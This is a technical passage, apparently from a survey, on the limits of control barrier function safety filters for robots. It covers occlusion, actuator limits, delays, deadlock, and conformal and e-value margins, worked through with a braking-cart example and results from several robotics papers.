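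Occlusion, where one object hides another, violates the assumption. Suppose the cart drives at 2 m/s towards a wall 5 m away, past a shelf that hides a box only 0.4 m ahead. Until the box comes into view, h is 4.5 m and the filter does not brake. When the box appears, h drops at once to 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 m. The cart has satisfied its barrier condition at every moment, but it can no longer avoid hitting the box. A filter could treat every hidden space as an obstacle, but this would limit the cart to 1.8 m/s at that point and slow it at each shelf. Derajić's analysis excludes obstacles that appear from behind something else.

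### A negative barrier value on a delivery robot

Derajić's filter calculates the distance to the nearest observed obstacle and subtracts a learned correction:

h(x, o) = distance to the nearest observed obstacle − r(x, o),  r ≥ 0.

The correction r accounts for the robot's speed and turning limits, like the term v²/(2a) for the cart. The network learns it from numerical solutions that identify the states from which the robot can still avoid a collision. The form of the network's output makes r non-negative, so h never exceeds the distance, and a state inside an observed obstacle never counts as safe, however badly the network is trained. The proof rules out only this kind of mistake. It does not show that the robot can stay in the set where h ≥ 0, and Derajić does not verify the barrier condition itself.

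In the hardware test, which also appears in *ORN-CBF* (2025), a delivery robot drove at constant speed through ten random arrangements of static obstacles with each method. The networks had been trained only on synthetic data. The best planner without a filter completed seven of the ten runs. The simplest planner completed two without a filter and all ten with the learned filter. A variant without the distance formula also completed all ten, so the test gives no evidence that the formula itself prevented collisions. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. In a larger simulated test with a quadrotor, the same kind of filter succeeded in 91.5% of 200 runs, and the failures included collisions.

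During the delivery robot's runs, the barrier value h occasionally became slightly negative. Derajić suggests model mismatch or measurement noise as possible causes. At those moments the robot was outside its certified set, so the invariance proof no longer applied. The robot did not hit anything, because the program had enlarged every obstacle by a safety margin before calculating the distance, and the filter quickly brought h back above zero. The margin's size was not based on a bound on the sensing error, and the runs do not show how large a violation it could absorb.

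### Training safety into the controller

Another response to poor state estimates is to use the filter only in training, where the simulator provides the exact state. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) do this for a humanoid robot in *CBF-RL*, arguing that noisy state estimation makes an explicit filter hard to use on the real machine. The cart would have this problem at low speed, where its braking limit becomes very sensitive to the measured distance, so a reading that jumps back and forth would make the braking fluctuate too.

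The controller is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward. At each simulated step, the network proposes a velocity, a barrier filter corrects it, and the robot carries out the corrected command. The reward falls when the proposal violates the barrier condition, and falls further the more the filter has to change it, so the network learns to propose commands that need no correction. After training, the network runs without the filter and maps noisy sensor readings directly to actions.

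Yang and colleagues compared several versions on a simple simulated task in which a robot moves to a goal among obstacles. The table shows the share of 1,000 random environments in which the robot reached the goal without a collision.

| Training | With the filter in use | Without the filter in use |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
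| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

A network trained with only the filter does worse when the filter is removed than a network trained with no safety measures, probably because its training never included the consequences of its mistakes. The safety reward accounts for most of the improvement. In tests with random disturbances to the robot's velocity and no filter, the network trained with both the filter and the reward succeeded in 91.7% of environments, compared with 87.6% for the network trained with the reward alone. The disturbances affected the robot's motion, not its position reading, so the comparison does not test the problem that motivated the method.

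The hardware tests do include real sensing errors. A Unitree G1 humanoid located obstacles with a depth camera and avoided them even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed stairs 0.3 m high without a camera view of the steps. With a controller trained without the barrier terms, the robot caught its feet and stumbled.

The method gives up the check on each command. An active filter enforces the barrier condition at the estimated state, and with a valid error bound this extends to the true state. Yang and colleagues prove a safety bound only for simulated motion with the filter active, in a simplified model where the robot moves exactly at the commanded velocity. Nothing enforces the barrier condition on the real humanoid, and they do not verify the trained network. In the simple task, where the filter had the exact state, removing it raised failures from 10 to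 73 in 1,000. Without a usable bound on the sensing error, a filter guarantees nothing about the true state, so dropping it may be reasonable, but the evidence for safety then consists entirely of test runs.

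## Actuator limits, delay and conflicts between safety and progress

Even with a correct model and an exact state estimate, a filter depends on motors that have limited strength and respond late. If commands were unlimited, some command would satisfy the barrier condition wherever commands affect ḣ. Within real limits, there may be no such command, and the quadratic program then has no solution.

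### When no allowed command is strong enough

The cart's certificate, h = d − v²/(2a), avoids this problem because it includes the braking limit a. Many certificates come from a more general method, the high-order control barrier function, which does not include the limit. The method starts from the obvious quantity, here the distance d, and differentiates it until the command u appears. The first derivative of d is −v and the second is −u, so d has relative degree two.

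The recipe then imposes a barrier condition twice. The first, ḋ ≥ −γ₁d, means that v ≤ γ₁d, and this defines the safe set. The second keeps the margin γ₁d − v from becoming negative, which requires

u ≤ γ₂(γ₁d − v) − γ₁v.

With unlimited brakes, this always has a solution. On the boundary of the safe set, where v = γ₁d, the cart has to brake at γ₁v, which grows with speed. The table uses γ₁ = 2 per second and brakes that deliver at most 4 m/s².

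| Speed (m/s) | Distance on the boundary (m) | Braking required (m/s²) | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 12 | 4.5 |

At 3 m/s, no allowed command satisfies the condition, although the cart can still stop in time. At 6 m/s, the certificate classifies the state as safe, but the cart hits the wall at 3.5 m/s even under full braking. Lowering γ₁ to 0.67 makes the condition feasible up to 6 m/s, but at 2 m/s the cart then has to stay at least 3 m from the wall, six times its stopping distance.

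*Sim2CBF* (Knoedler, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways to construct a barrier function that always leaves an allowed command. High-order barrier functions need carefully chosen auxiliary functions, and neural ones must be verified separately. Backup barrier functions, like the one on the Segway with the stereo camera, guarantee that an allowed command exists, but they require a backup controller and a small safe region for it. A variant drops the region and simulates an arbitrary controller for a fixed time, but in general it guarantees safety only over that time.

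A less obvious limit is that a quadrotor can push only along its own axis, so it has to rotate before it can brake. *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026) identifies, from 108 responses to rotation commands on a detailed simulated quadrotor, a lag of 0.047 s followed by rotation at up to 3.05 radians per second. The simulation adds a control delay of 0.10 s. To go from leaning 30° forwards to leaning 30° backwards, such a vehicle needs 0.10 + 0.047 + 0.34 = 0.49 s, and at 5 m/s it covers about 2.5 m in that time. A certificate that checks only whether the thrust is strong enough would not account for this distance.

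### What a slack variable does

Engineers usually make sure that the program returns a command by adding a slack variable s:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² + ps² over allowed u and s ≥ 0,
subject to ḣ ≥ −γh − s.

A large enough s satisfies the constraint in any state. The weight p penalizes slack, so the filter should use it only when necessary. Whenever s is positive, though, the command violates the original barrier condition and the invariance proof no longer applies. The robot may still be safe, like the cart at 3 m/s in the table. If s never exceeds some value S, the argument for model error also applies here, and h cannot fall below −S/γ. But S is rarely known in advance, because it depends on how far the motors fall short of what the barrier condition requires.

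With a squared penalty, the filter also uses slack when it does not need to. Take the cart with its original certificate at 1 m and 2 m/s, where γ = 2 and the performance controller proposes accelerating at 1 m/s². The barrier condition requires u ≤ −2, which is well within the brakes' limit. With slack, the constraint becomes u ≤ −2 + 2s, and the optimal slack is s = 6/(4 + p). The cart therefore brakes at 1.88 m/s² instead of 2 for p = 100, and at 1.14 m/s² for p = 10. A penalty proportional to s avoids this if its weight is large enough. In this state, any weight of at least 12 gives s = 0. The required weight changes with the state, so the engineer needs one that works in every state.

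A log of s shows how often the proof did not apply, which was on about 1% of time steps in the racing tests with reduced friction.

### Training a certificate within the limits

Dawson and colleagues describe how to use the same slack variable in training. At each sampled state, the training program solves the relaxed problem over the allowed commands only and adds the remaining slack, which measures how far the motors fall short, to the loss. Differentiable convex programming, which calculates how the solution of an optimisation problem changes with its inputs, lets gradient descent adjust the certificate's weights to reduce this slack.

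Suppose the cart's training starts with a network close to h = d. At 0.3 m and 2 m/s, full braking leaves a large slack. Training can reduce it by lowering h at fast states near the wall, as the term v²/(2a) does in the formula, but only if the designer has not labelled those states as safe. If the designer labels every state short of a collision as safe, no network can meet the training conditions, because a collision is already inevitable from some of those states.

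This requires solving an optimisation problem for every training state before deployment, but the controller then never sends a command outside the motors' limits. Staying within those limits is a weaker property than zero slack, which a verifier still has to prove for the whole region. Dawson and colleagues also suggest rewarding certificates that allow more commands, which would interfere less with the performance controller, but they note that few researchers have explored this.

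### Commands held between updates

The barrier proof assumes that the filter recalculates the command at every instant. A computer does so every Δt seconds and holds the command in between, while the state keeps changing. For the braking cart, this has little effect on safety. If the filter sets the braking when the margin is h₀, then ḣ starts at −γh₀ and moves towards zero as the cart slows, so the margin one update later is at least (1 − γΔt)h₀. With γ = 2 and 20 updates per second, at least 90% of the margin remains. If γΔt exceeds 1, this bound no longer guarantees safety, because a single held command could use up more than the whole margin.

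On other robots, the barrier condition can hold at one update and fail before the next. The standard correction is to add a margin, calculated much as for a verification grid. If the barrier condition has Lipschitz constant L and the state changes at a rate of at most M, the filter has to satisfy the condition by at least LMΔt at each update, where Δt is the update period, so halving the period halves the margin.

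*Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) imposes the condition at every state that the robot could reach before the next update under any allowed command. This is more cautious than necessary, but using only the states reachable under the chosen command would make the constraint nonlinear in that command. Near the boundary, the stricter condition may have no solution, and the robot then uses its backup controller.

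In a simulated test, a Segway with noisy sensors and a state estimator had to stay within 0.5 m of the centre of its starting area. An ordinary barrier filter kept it inside at 40 updates per second but not at 20. The filter also failed when the command took effect 30 ms late. The robust version kept the Segway inside.

*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) includes a result for filters without the extra margin. For any small excursion beyond the boundary that the designer will tolerate, the robot stays in the slightly enlarged set if the error caused by holding the command is below a certain limit. Fast enough updates keep the error below that limit.

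Fast updates do not help when the filter cannot influence ḣ. The cart's command enters ḣ multiplied by −v/a, which is zero at a standstill. Every command then satisfies the barrier condition equally well, so the filter passes on the performance controller's command unchanged. Suppose the boundary is a painted line and the cart stands exactly on it while the controller still commands 1 m/s². In continuous time, the filter would brake as soon as the cart moved. At 20 updates per second, the cart accelerates for 50 ms before the filter brakes it to a stop. The cart is standing still at the next update, so the cycle repeats. If the filter has a slack variable with a heavy enough penalty to brake fully each time, the cart creeps over the line at about 1.6 cm per second.

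*Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the same failure at 1,000 updates per second. The simulated system has two state variables, one the rate of change of the other, and its parameters come from flight data of a real quadrotor. The safe set is an ellipse. When the system reaches the states where the command has no effect on ḣ, the filter stops correcting and the system leaves the safe set. Another symptom is chattering, in which the filter switches rapidly between active and inactive.

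They propose three remedies, which they report testing in simulation and on a real quadrotor:

- The filter can pull its command towards a safe backup controller as its own influence weakens. For the cart, whose influence is weak at every low speed, a backup that simply brakes would prevent it from ever starting, even 10 m from the wall. Brunke and colleagues warn that the backup has to bring the robot back to states where the filter works.
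- The designer can shift or rotate the safe set so that the filter is inactive only where the performance controller is known to be safe. The new barrier function then needs its own verification.
- Several flat-sided barrier functions can replace the curved one, each chosen so that the command always affects it. The resulting safe set is convex, which can be restrictive, and following the original shape closely takes more constraints.

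*Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) combines several barrier functions with an upper limit on the time between updates, so its safety result also covers motion between updates.

### Delay and prediction

A certificate-based filter looks only one step ahead, and Dawson and colleagues report that it can run at least ten times as fast as robust model-predictive control, which plans over many steps. If the filter updates 1,000 times per second, the cart travels only 2 mm between updates when moving at 2 m/s. But a fast filter does not shorten the time a camera needs to deliver an image or a brake needs to build up force.

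If these delays add up to 50 ms, the cart travels 0.1 m at 2 m/s before a new command takes effect. If a filter ignores the delay and commands full braking 0.5 m from the wall, braking starts at 0.4 m and the cart hits the wall at 0.9 m/s. At 10 m/s, the cart would travel 0.5 m during the same delay.

The usual correction is to predict the state the robot will be in when the command takes effect. Singletary and colleagues assume the delay is a whole number of update periods. Their program stores the commands sent but not yet in effect, simulates the model forward under them, and applies the barrier condition at the predicted state. The constraint remains linear in the new command.

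Knowing the pending commands reduces the distance a cart must keep from a wall. If full braking is already pending, a cart at 2 m/s can safely be as close as 0.5 m to the wall. If an acceleration of 1 m/s² is pending, it has to be at least 0.63 m away. A fixed allowance for delay would always have to be large enough for the second case.

The prediction relies on an accurate model, since the robot cannot react to anything unexpected until the delay has passed. The robot also has to start far enough inside the safe set to stay there until its first command takes effect. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) considers errors in the estimated delay, which give the filter the wrong predicted state even when the equations of motion are perfect. If the cart's delay is 80 ms instead of the assumed 50 ms, the cart loses another 6 cm of stopping distance and hits the wall at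 0.7 m/s. The paper proposes adding a margin for prediction error to the barrier condition, so the engineer again needs an error bound.

Compensating for delay also helps on physical robots. In *Feedback Linearization for Quadrotors with a Learned Acceleration Error Model* (2021), a real quadrotor flew repeated 3 m steps with and without compensation for the delay in its thrust. Compensation significantly reduced altitude errors and oscillations. The controller had no barrier function, so the test measured tracking rather than safety.

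### Deadlock in front of an obstacle

A filter can satisfy every condition so far and still prevent the robot from doing its job. For example, a robot might move at exactly the commanded velocity, with a performance controller that always heads straight for the goal. A round pillar of radius 1 m is centred 2 m from the goal, and the robot is touching it at the point farthest from the goal. The controller proposes a velocity straight into the pillar, and the nearest velocity the filter allows is zero, so the robot stays there.

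A small offset breaks this deadlock. If the robot touches the pillar 1 cm to one side, a small part of the proposed velocity points along the surface, so the robot starts to slide and is a quarter of the way round after about 2.6 seconds. A wide flat wall facing the goal is worse, because the part of the proposed velocity along the wall points towards the spot closest to the goal. A robot that meets the wall anywhere slides to that spot and stops.

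Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give the exact condition for such unwanted equilibria. Write f̃ for the motion under the performance controller alone. For a filter that minimises ‖u − u_nom‖², a state other than the goal is an equilibrium exactly when

h = 0 and f̃ = δ g gᵀ∇h for some δ < 0,

where g is the matrix that multiplies the command in the equations of motion. The filter's correction points along g gᵀ∇h, so the condition describes a state on the boundary where the correction cancels the proposed motion completely. The condition gives the same equilibria for every valid choice of h and α that describes the same safe set. Making γ larger or smaller therefore cannot remove them.

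For systems with two state variables, Mestres and colleagues also count the unwanted equilibria. A bounded obstacle produces an odd number of them, 2l − 1, so there is always at least one. Of these, l are saddle points, which the robot escapes after almost any small push, as it does at the pillar. Stable unwanted equilibria can occur even when the safe set is convex, and for one non-convex obstacle they occur with every performance controller that would otherwise reach the goal.

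The filtered robot can also circle forever in a limit cycle or move away without bound. Under mild assumptions, suitable filter parameters keep the motion bounded. In two dimensions, they also rule out limit cycles, so the robot ends up either at the goal or at an unwanted equilibrium.

Adding a Lyapunov condition to the program does not resolve the conflict, because it may be impossible to satisfy the safety and Lyapunov conditions at once. Designers usually relax the Lyapunov condition, as in the adaptive cruise control example, and so give up the proof that the robot reaches its goal. Dawson and colleagues describe a ground robot that suspends the Lyapunov condition when it gets stuck. It keeps h constant and moves around the obstacle until it finds a state from which it can approach the goal safely. This worked in a laboratory test in which somebody threw a new obstacle in front of the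 robot. The drawbacks are a partly random detour and a second mode of operation that needs its own proof. Alternatively, the designer can look for a single function that satisfies the conditions for both safety and progress, and so certifies both.

### Variables that the barrier function ignores

A barrier function may leave out part of the state. For a pole balanced on a cart, a designer might certify only that the pole leans by less than 60°. The filter can hold the pole inside that limit by driving the cart further and further to one side. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, analyse when this happens and give a small linear example:

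ẋ₁ = x₂,  ẋ₂ = u,  ẋ₃ = 3x₁ + x₂ + bx₃.

The safety requirement is x₁ ≥ 0. Since the command appears only in the second derivative of x₁, they use the high-order recipe, with constants 2 and 3. The filter then keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ non-negative. Rewriting the third equation shows what this does to x₃:

ẋ₃ = (2x₁ + x₂) + x₁ + bx₃.

The first two terms cannot be negative while the filter works. If b = −1, x₃ decays by itself and the other variables have no lasting effect on it. In the simulation of this case, the filtered system reached its goal. If b = 1, then ẋ₃ ≥ x₃, so any positive x₃ grows at least as fast as eᵗ. Starting from 0.1, it exceeds 2,000 within ten seconds. The barrier value h = x₁ stays non-negative throughout, so a monitor that checks only h would not detect this growth.

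Without the filter, a standard linear controller brought all three variables to the goal for both values of b. To reduce a positive x₃ when b = 1, the controller has to make 3x₁ + x₂ negative, which means letting x₁ fall quickly. The filter blocks this even when x₁ would have stayed above zero.

A less restrictive filter would help only in some cases. For b = 1, the difference x₃ − x₁ changes at the rate (x₃ − x₁) + 4x₁. If x₃ starts above x₁, the difference therefore grows exponentially as long as x₁ ≥ 0, whatever the controller does. From those states, the safety requirement itself is incompatible with stability.

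A system is minimum-phase if its remaining variables stay stable while the controller holds the chosen output at zero. Choi and colleagues adapt this idea to barrier functions. A filter lets a command exceed what the barrier condition needs but never fall short of it, so it can push the remaining variables in only one direction. Their condition requires that this one-sided push can stabilise those variables. For a linear system with a single command, this is possible only if the variables are stable without any push, which here means b < 0. When the condition fails, as it does for b = 1, they advise against using the filter.

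Even when the condition holds, an ordinary filter may not be enough. In a simulation of the cart and pole with drag, the condition held, but an ordinary filter let the cart drift. A command designed to satisfy the barrier condition and also steady the cart worked with γ = 10 per second but not with γ = 2 per second, because the cart can be brought back only if the pole responds quickly.

A second actuator makes the problem easier. The team removed the drag and added a motor at the pole's hinge. The performance controller used this motor to bring the pole to 55° but overshot the 60° limit. An ordinary filter prevented the overshoot by pushing the cart, which then drifted away. When the team added a Lyapunov condition on the cart's position and speed, the filter kept the pole within its limit, brought it to 55° and stopped the drift. This remedy requires an extra motor and a second condition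 compatible with the first.

All these results come from simulations that put no limits on the commands. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that real limits could rule out the command that steadies the remaining variables. Their theorem requires a large γ, which makes this more likely because each correction comes later and must then be stronger.

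## Distribution shift and statistical certificates

Every margin in the previous sections depends on a bound on the model error, the sensing error or the error that remains after a robot has learned a correction. Engineers can seldom derive such a bound from physics, so they estimate it from recorded runs. Conformal prediction converts past errors into a bound on the next one without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution, but it does assume that the next run resembles the recorded ones. Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions during data collection and those in deployment, breaks this assumption, and a robot can cause the shift itself by starting to use the bound.

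### Split conformal prediction

Suppose an engineer wants a margin r for the cart but does not know how worn its brakes are. She records n calibration runs with one controller, from random starting states, and notes the largest model error in each run. She then chooses α, the share of future runs that may exceed the bound, and takes the kth smallest of the n errors, where

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, k is 0.95 × 100 = 95, so r is the 95th smallest error.

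The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. If the 99 recorded runs and a new run are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 runs is equally likely, the new run's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. With a probability of at least 95%, its rank is 95 or lower, and the error is then no larger than r. If k is larger than n, the method gives no finite bound, so a finite bound requires at least 19 recorded runs for α = 0.05 and at least 999 for α = 0.001.

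The engineer records one number per run because independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but successive moments of a single run are not. A cart that is braking hard now, for example, was probably braking hard a millisecond ago. Sensors also miss what happens between measurements, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add LΔt to the largest measured error, where L is an upper bound on how fast the error can change and Δt is the time between measurements.

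The proof behind the robust barrier condition applies to a new run if the model error stays below r throughout. With the conformal r, the error stays below r in at least 95% of runs on average. The proof does not cover the other runs, though they may still be safe.

### What the 95% refers to

The probability is an average over two random draws, the calibration runs and the new run. For a particular set of 99 calibration runs, the share of later runs that stay within the bound may be higher or lower than 95%. In about one set in twenty, that share is below 91%. An engineer with one robot has only one such set and cannot tell whether its share is unusually low.

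A stricter version holds for the calibration set in hand, with a confidence of 1 − δ. It lowers α to

ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

and takes k = ⌈(1 − ᾱ)n⌉. With α = δ = 0.05, ᾱ is positive only if there are at least 600 runs, and with exactly 600 the bound is the largest error of all. With 200 runs, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is the 198th smallest error, whereas the ordinary formula would give the 181st.

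The average also covers starting states. If one run in twenty begins on a ramp, the bound could fail in all of those runs and still hold in 95% of runs overall. The bound also covers only runs no longer than the recorded ones, because a robot that moves for an hour has more chances to encounter a large error than one that moves for a minute.

A bound for one run also does not hold with the same probability across many runs. A robot that makes 20 runs a day exceeds a 95% bound about once a day. To get a bound that covers this robot in this room for a whole year, the engineer would have to treat the year as one run, and with α = 0.05 she would need at least 19 years of recorded data.

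### A margin that invalidates itself

The conformal guarantee holds only for the controller that produced the calibration runs. Using the new margin changes the controller, so the guarantee doesn't cover the new one. This is the same circular problem that arises with robustness margins.

The cart with the worn brakes has a model error equal to a quarter of the braking command. If the controller never brakes harder than 2 m/s² in the calibration runs, the error never exceeds 0.5 m/s², however many runs the engineer records, and she sets r to 0.5. With this margin, the filter allows the cart to be 0.57 m from the wall at 2 m/s, where it has to brake at the full 4 m/s². The error is then 1 m/s², twice the margin, so the cart needs 0.67 m to stop and hits the wall at about 0.76 m/s.

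Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which the margin makes a safe system leave its safe set in every run. The state x is a single number, the safe set is x ≥ 0, and the starting state is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The model and the true motion are

model: ẋ = u,  truth: ẋ = −(1 + x)u.

The model therefore has the wrong sign, and a command that should raise x lowers it.

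The calibration controller always sends u = −0.3. In truth this makes x grow at the rate 0.3(1 + x), away from the boundary, so every calibration run is safe. The model error at state x has size 0.3(2 + x), which grows with x. Over runs of 2 seconds, the largest error in a run lies between 0.85 and 1.39, depending on the starting state. For α = 0.1, the bound is

r = 0.3(1 + 1.9e^0.6) ≈ 1.34.

The conformal bound would approach this exact value with unlimited data, so the failure does not come from having too few runs.

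With h = x, γ = 0.5 and this r, the filter's robust condition is u + 0.5x ≥ 1.34. The old command of −0.3 violates this for every x between 0 and 1, so the filter replaces it with u = 1.34 − 0.5x. Under the model, x would rise quickly, but it actually falls at the rate (1 + x)(1.34 − 0.5x), and even a run that starts at x = 1 crosses the boundary after 0.63 seconds. The error in each of these runs exceeds 2.5, while no calibration run had an error above 1.4.

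The margin caused the whole failure. Without it, the filter would have sent the larger of −0.3 and −0.5x, which is never positive in the safe set, so x could not have fallen and the filter would have been safe. No larger margin would have helped, because at x = 0 the filter sends a command of at least r, and the error is twice the command.

An engineer would soon notice if a real robot's model had the wrong sign everywhere, but the error can be confined to conditions that the calibration runs never reach. With the learned racing filter, such a reversal occurred when the car's front tyres ran out of grip.

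### Updating the margin in episodes

The repair that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose is to move the margin in steps and to pay for each step in advance. In episode j, the robot uses the margin rⱼ, and the engineer records a fresh set of runs and computes their conformal bound qⱼ. This bound is valid for the current controller. The next margin has to cover it plus the most that the error can grow because the controller changes:

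rⱼ₊₁ ≥ qⱼ + κ|rⱼ₊₁ − rⱼ|.

The constant κ limits how much the largest error in a run can change, from the same starting state, when the margin changes by one unit. If κ < 1, the smallest solution is

rⱼ₊₁ = (qⱼ − κrⱼ)/(1 − κ) if qⱼ ≥ rⱼ,
rⱼ₊₁ = (qⱼ + κrⱼ)/(1 + κ) if qⱼ < rⱼ.

For example, suppose the current margin is 2, the recorded errors give a bound of 1, and κ is 0.3. The formula gives a next margin of 1.6/1.3 = 1.23, rather than 1, to account for the effect of the change. If the recorded bound were 2.5, the next margin would be 2.71.

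With confidence 1 − δ over the calibration runs, each new controller keeps the robot in its safe set with probability at least 1 − α. This confidence applies to each episode separately. With δ = 0.05, the risks of error over 20 episodes add up to 100%, so the theorem gives no joint guarantee for all 20.

Besides a valid robust barrier function, the argument also requires that the starting states follow the same distribution in every episode and are the only source of randomness, because the proof compares two controllers from the same start. The repair therefore covers the distribution shift that a new margin causes, but not shifts from other causes, such as a wet floor or a worn tyre.

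The engineer also needs κ, which depends on how strongly the commands react to the margin and on how sensitive the motion and the model error are to the commands. The value given by the formula for κ grows exponentially with the length of a run, so it may be too large to use for long runs. The alternative is to estimate the sensitivity from data, with some loss of confidence. In the example with the wrong sign, each unit of margin adds at least 2 units of error, so κ is at least 2 and the update formula does not apply.

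If κ is below 1/3, the margin settles close to its ideal value, which equals the conformal bound of the controller that uses that margin. Errors in estimating the bound can move the margin away from this value by up to 1/(1 − 3κ) times their size, or 10 times their size when κ = 0.3.

The team tested the method in three simulations. In the largest comparison, a robot crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles, and an unmodelled force field turned its velocity near them. Each of the 20 episodes had 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs. The target was for at least 90% of runs to stay within the margin.

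| Method, in the last episode | Margin | Runs within the margin | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | not applicable | 26.2% |
| Bound from the first episode, never updated | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Latest bound, with no allowance for the change | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Latest bound, with the allowance (κ = 0.3) | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

The two simpler methods missed the 90% target, as the theory predicts. But all three margins prevented every violation of the safe set, and the largest margin is only 6% larger than the smallest. The maze experiment shows that ignoring the shift can invalidate the statistical claim, but not that correcting for it prevents collisions that a simpler margin would allow.

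In simulations of an inverted pendulum, the three methods ended with margins between 0.527 and 0.528 and stabilised it in every test run, compared with 36% of runs without a margin. The margin converged even though the simulation used κ = 0.8, well outside the range in which the theorem guarantees convergence.

The third simulation, a quadcopter flying between columns, shows the shift most clearly. A large margin made the quadcopter stop and start abruptly near the columns, which increased the error of a model that left out damping. With a margin of 2, it tried to avoid the whole group of columns. With the first episode's bound of 0.671, it entered the group and got stuck. It flew through and kept its distance when the margin was repeatedly updated.

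On a physical robot, the calibration runs would be a large part of the work. Twenty episodes of 200 runs each make 4,000 runs. At 12 seconds per run, as in the maze, that is more than 13 hours of motion, not counting the time to reset the robot between runs. The first controller would also have to be safe on hardware, although the mathematics does not require this.

### What other conformal methods need to know

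Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the conditions of use. Each run's weight is how often its condition occurs in use divided by how often it occurs in the calibration data. Suppose 90 of the cart's 99 calibration runs were on a dry floor and 9 were on a wet one, but half of its future runs will be on a wet floor. Each wet run then counts ten times as much as a dry one. Even so, nine wet runs are too few for the method to give a finite bound at α = 0.05 for a new run on a wet floor.

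The engineer needs to know the ratios, and the errors on a wet floor have to follow the same distribution as before. In practice she has to estimate the ratios, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that this can lower the share of runs that the bound covers. Reweighting cannot make up for data that contain no wet runs.

Distributionally robust methods replace the ratios with a limit on the total shift. For example, the engineer may assume that no event's probability changes by more than 3 percentage points between the calibration runs and deployment. A bound that covers 98% of runs under the old conditions then covers at least 95% under the new ones, so she takes the 98th smallest of 99 errors instead of the 95th. She does not have to say what will change, but she has to know the limit, and she cannot learn it from the calibration data. If the limit is 5 points or more, no finite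 bound is certain to cover 95% of runs.

The same kind of limit appears in certificates that a program learns directly from data. Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, in *LUCID*, describe a verifier that receives recorded transitions (a state, a command and the next state) instead of equations of motion. It looks for a function B that is at most η in the starting region, at least 1 in the unsafe region, and rises by at most c per step on average. Low values are safe here, the reverse of h. The probability of staying safe for T steps is then at least

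1 − (η + cT).

With η = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, this bound is 89% for 1,000 steps. For 10,000 steps it is below zero and guarantees nothing. At 1,000 updates per second, 10,000 steps take 10 seconds.

The verifier estimates the average next value of B for each state and command. To allow for a shift, it can widen a set of plausible distributions around this estimate. The guarantee holds if the user chooses an appropriate radius for that set. The method also assumes independent transitions, sampled evenly over all states and commands, and sensors that observe the full state. Sampling evenly avoids the circular problem, because the data remain representative when the controller changes. But it requires putting a real robot into every kind of state, including those close to a collision.

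Adaptive conformal methods require no knowledge of the shift. They adjust the bound after each error they observe. One variant, quantile tracking, raises the bound after a miss, when the error exceeds the bound, and lowers it slightly otherwise. With a target miss rate of 5%, it might add 0.095 m/s² after each miss and subtract 0.005 m/s² after each success, so that 19 successes cancel one miss. Over a long time, about 5% of steps are misses, however the errors change.

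This average does not protect the cart when it first reaches a wet floor. If the error jumps from 0.5 to 1 m/s², the bound covers the new error only after six misses, and the cart may have hit the wall by then. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that adaptive methods generally provide no probabilistic guarantee for the control task itself.

### Margins tested while the robot moves

A robot can also start with a large margin that is certain to be safe, and accept a smaller one only after collecting enough evidence for it. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) develops a test for this that needs neither a calibration set nor independent data.

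After each step, the program computes the loss, which is the amount by which the measured barrier value is lower than the model predicted. If the loss is no larger than the margin c, the true barrier condition held for that step. For each candidate c, the program tests the hypothesis that c has been too small at every step, meaning that the loss always had a probability of at least α of exceeding c.

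The evidence against this hypothesis starts at E = 1. After each step, the program multiplies it by

1 + λ(α − Z),

where Z is 1 if the loss exceeded c and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how strongly the evidence reacts. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, each step without an excess multiplies the evidence by 1.05, and each excess multiplies it by 0.55. The program accepts the candidate when E reaches 1/δ. For δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20, which takes 62 steps in a row without an excess. A single excess costs about 13 steps of progress.

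If the hypothesis is true, the multiplier is at most 1 on average, so the evidence does not tend to grow. The probability that E ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, by an inequality Jean Ville published in 1939. The program can therefore check after every step and stop at any point. An ordinary statistical test does not allow this, because repeating it after every new observation will eventually give a significant result by chance. The guarantee also holds despite the circular effect of the margin on the data, because it needs only the probability of an excess at each step given everything that has happened so far.

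An accepted margin has a weakness, however. The test proves, with confidence 1 − δ, that the risk of an excess was below α at some moment in the past, but not which moment. Before using the margin, the program has to bound how much the risk could have risen since. This bound has the form

L₁ × (change in state) + L₂ × (change in command) + Δ,

where Δ covers changes in the disturbance itself, such as stronger wind. The robot may use the margin only if the bound is at most α₀ − α, where α₀ is the highest risk per step that the engineer accepts. Otherwise it returns to the large margin. New tests start at regular intervals so that recent evidence is available.

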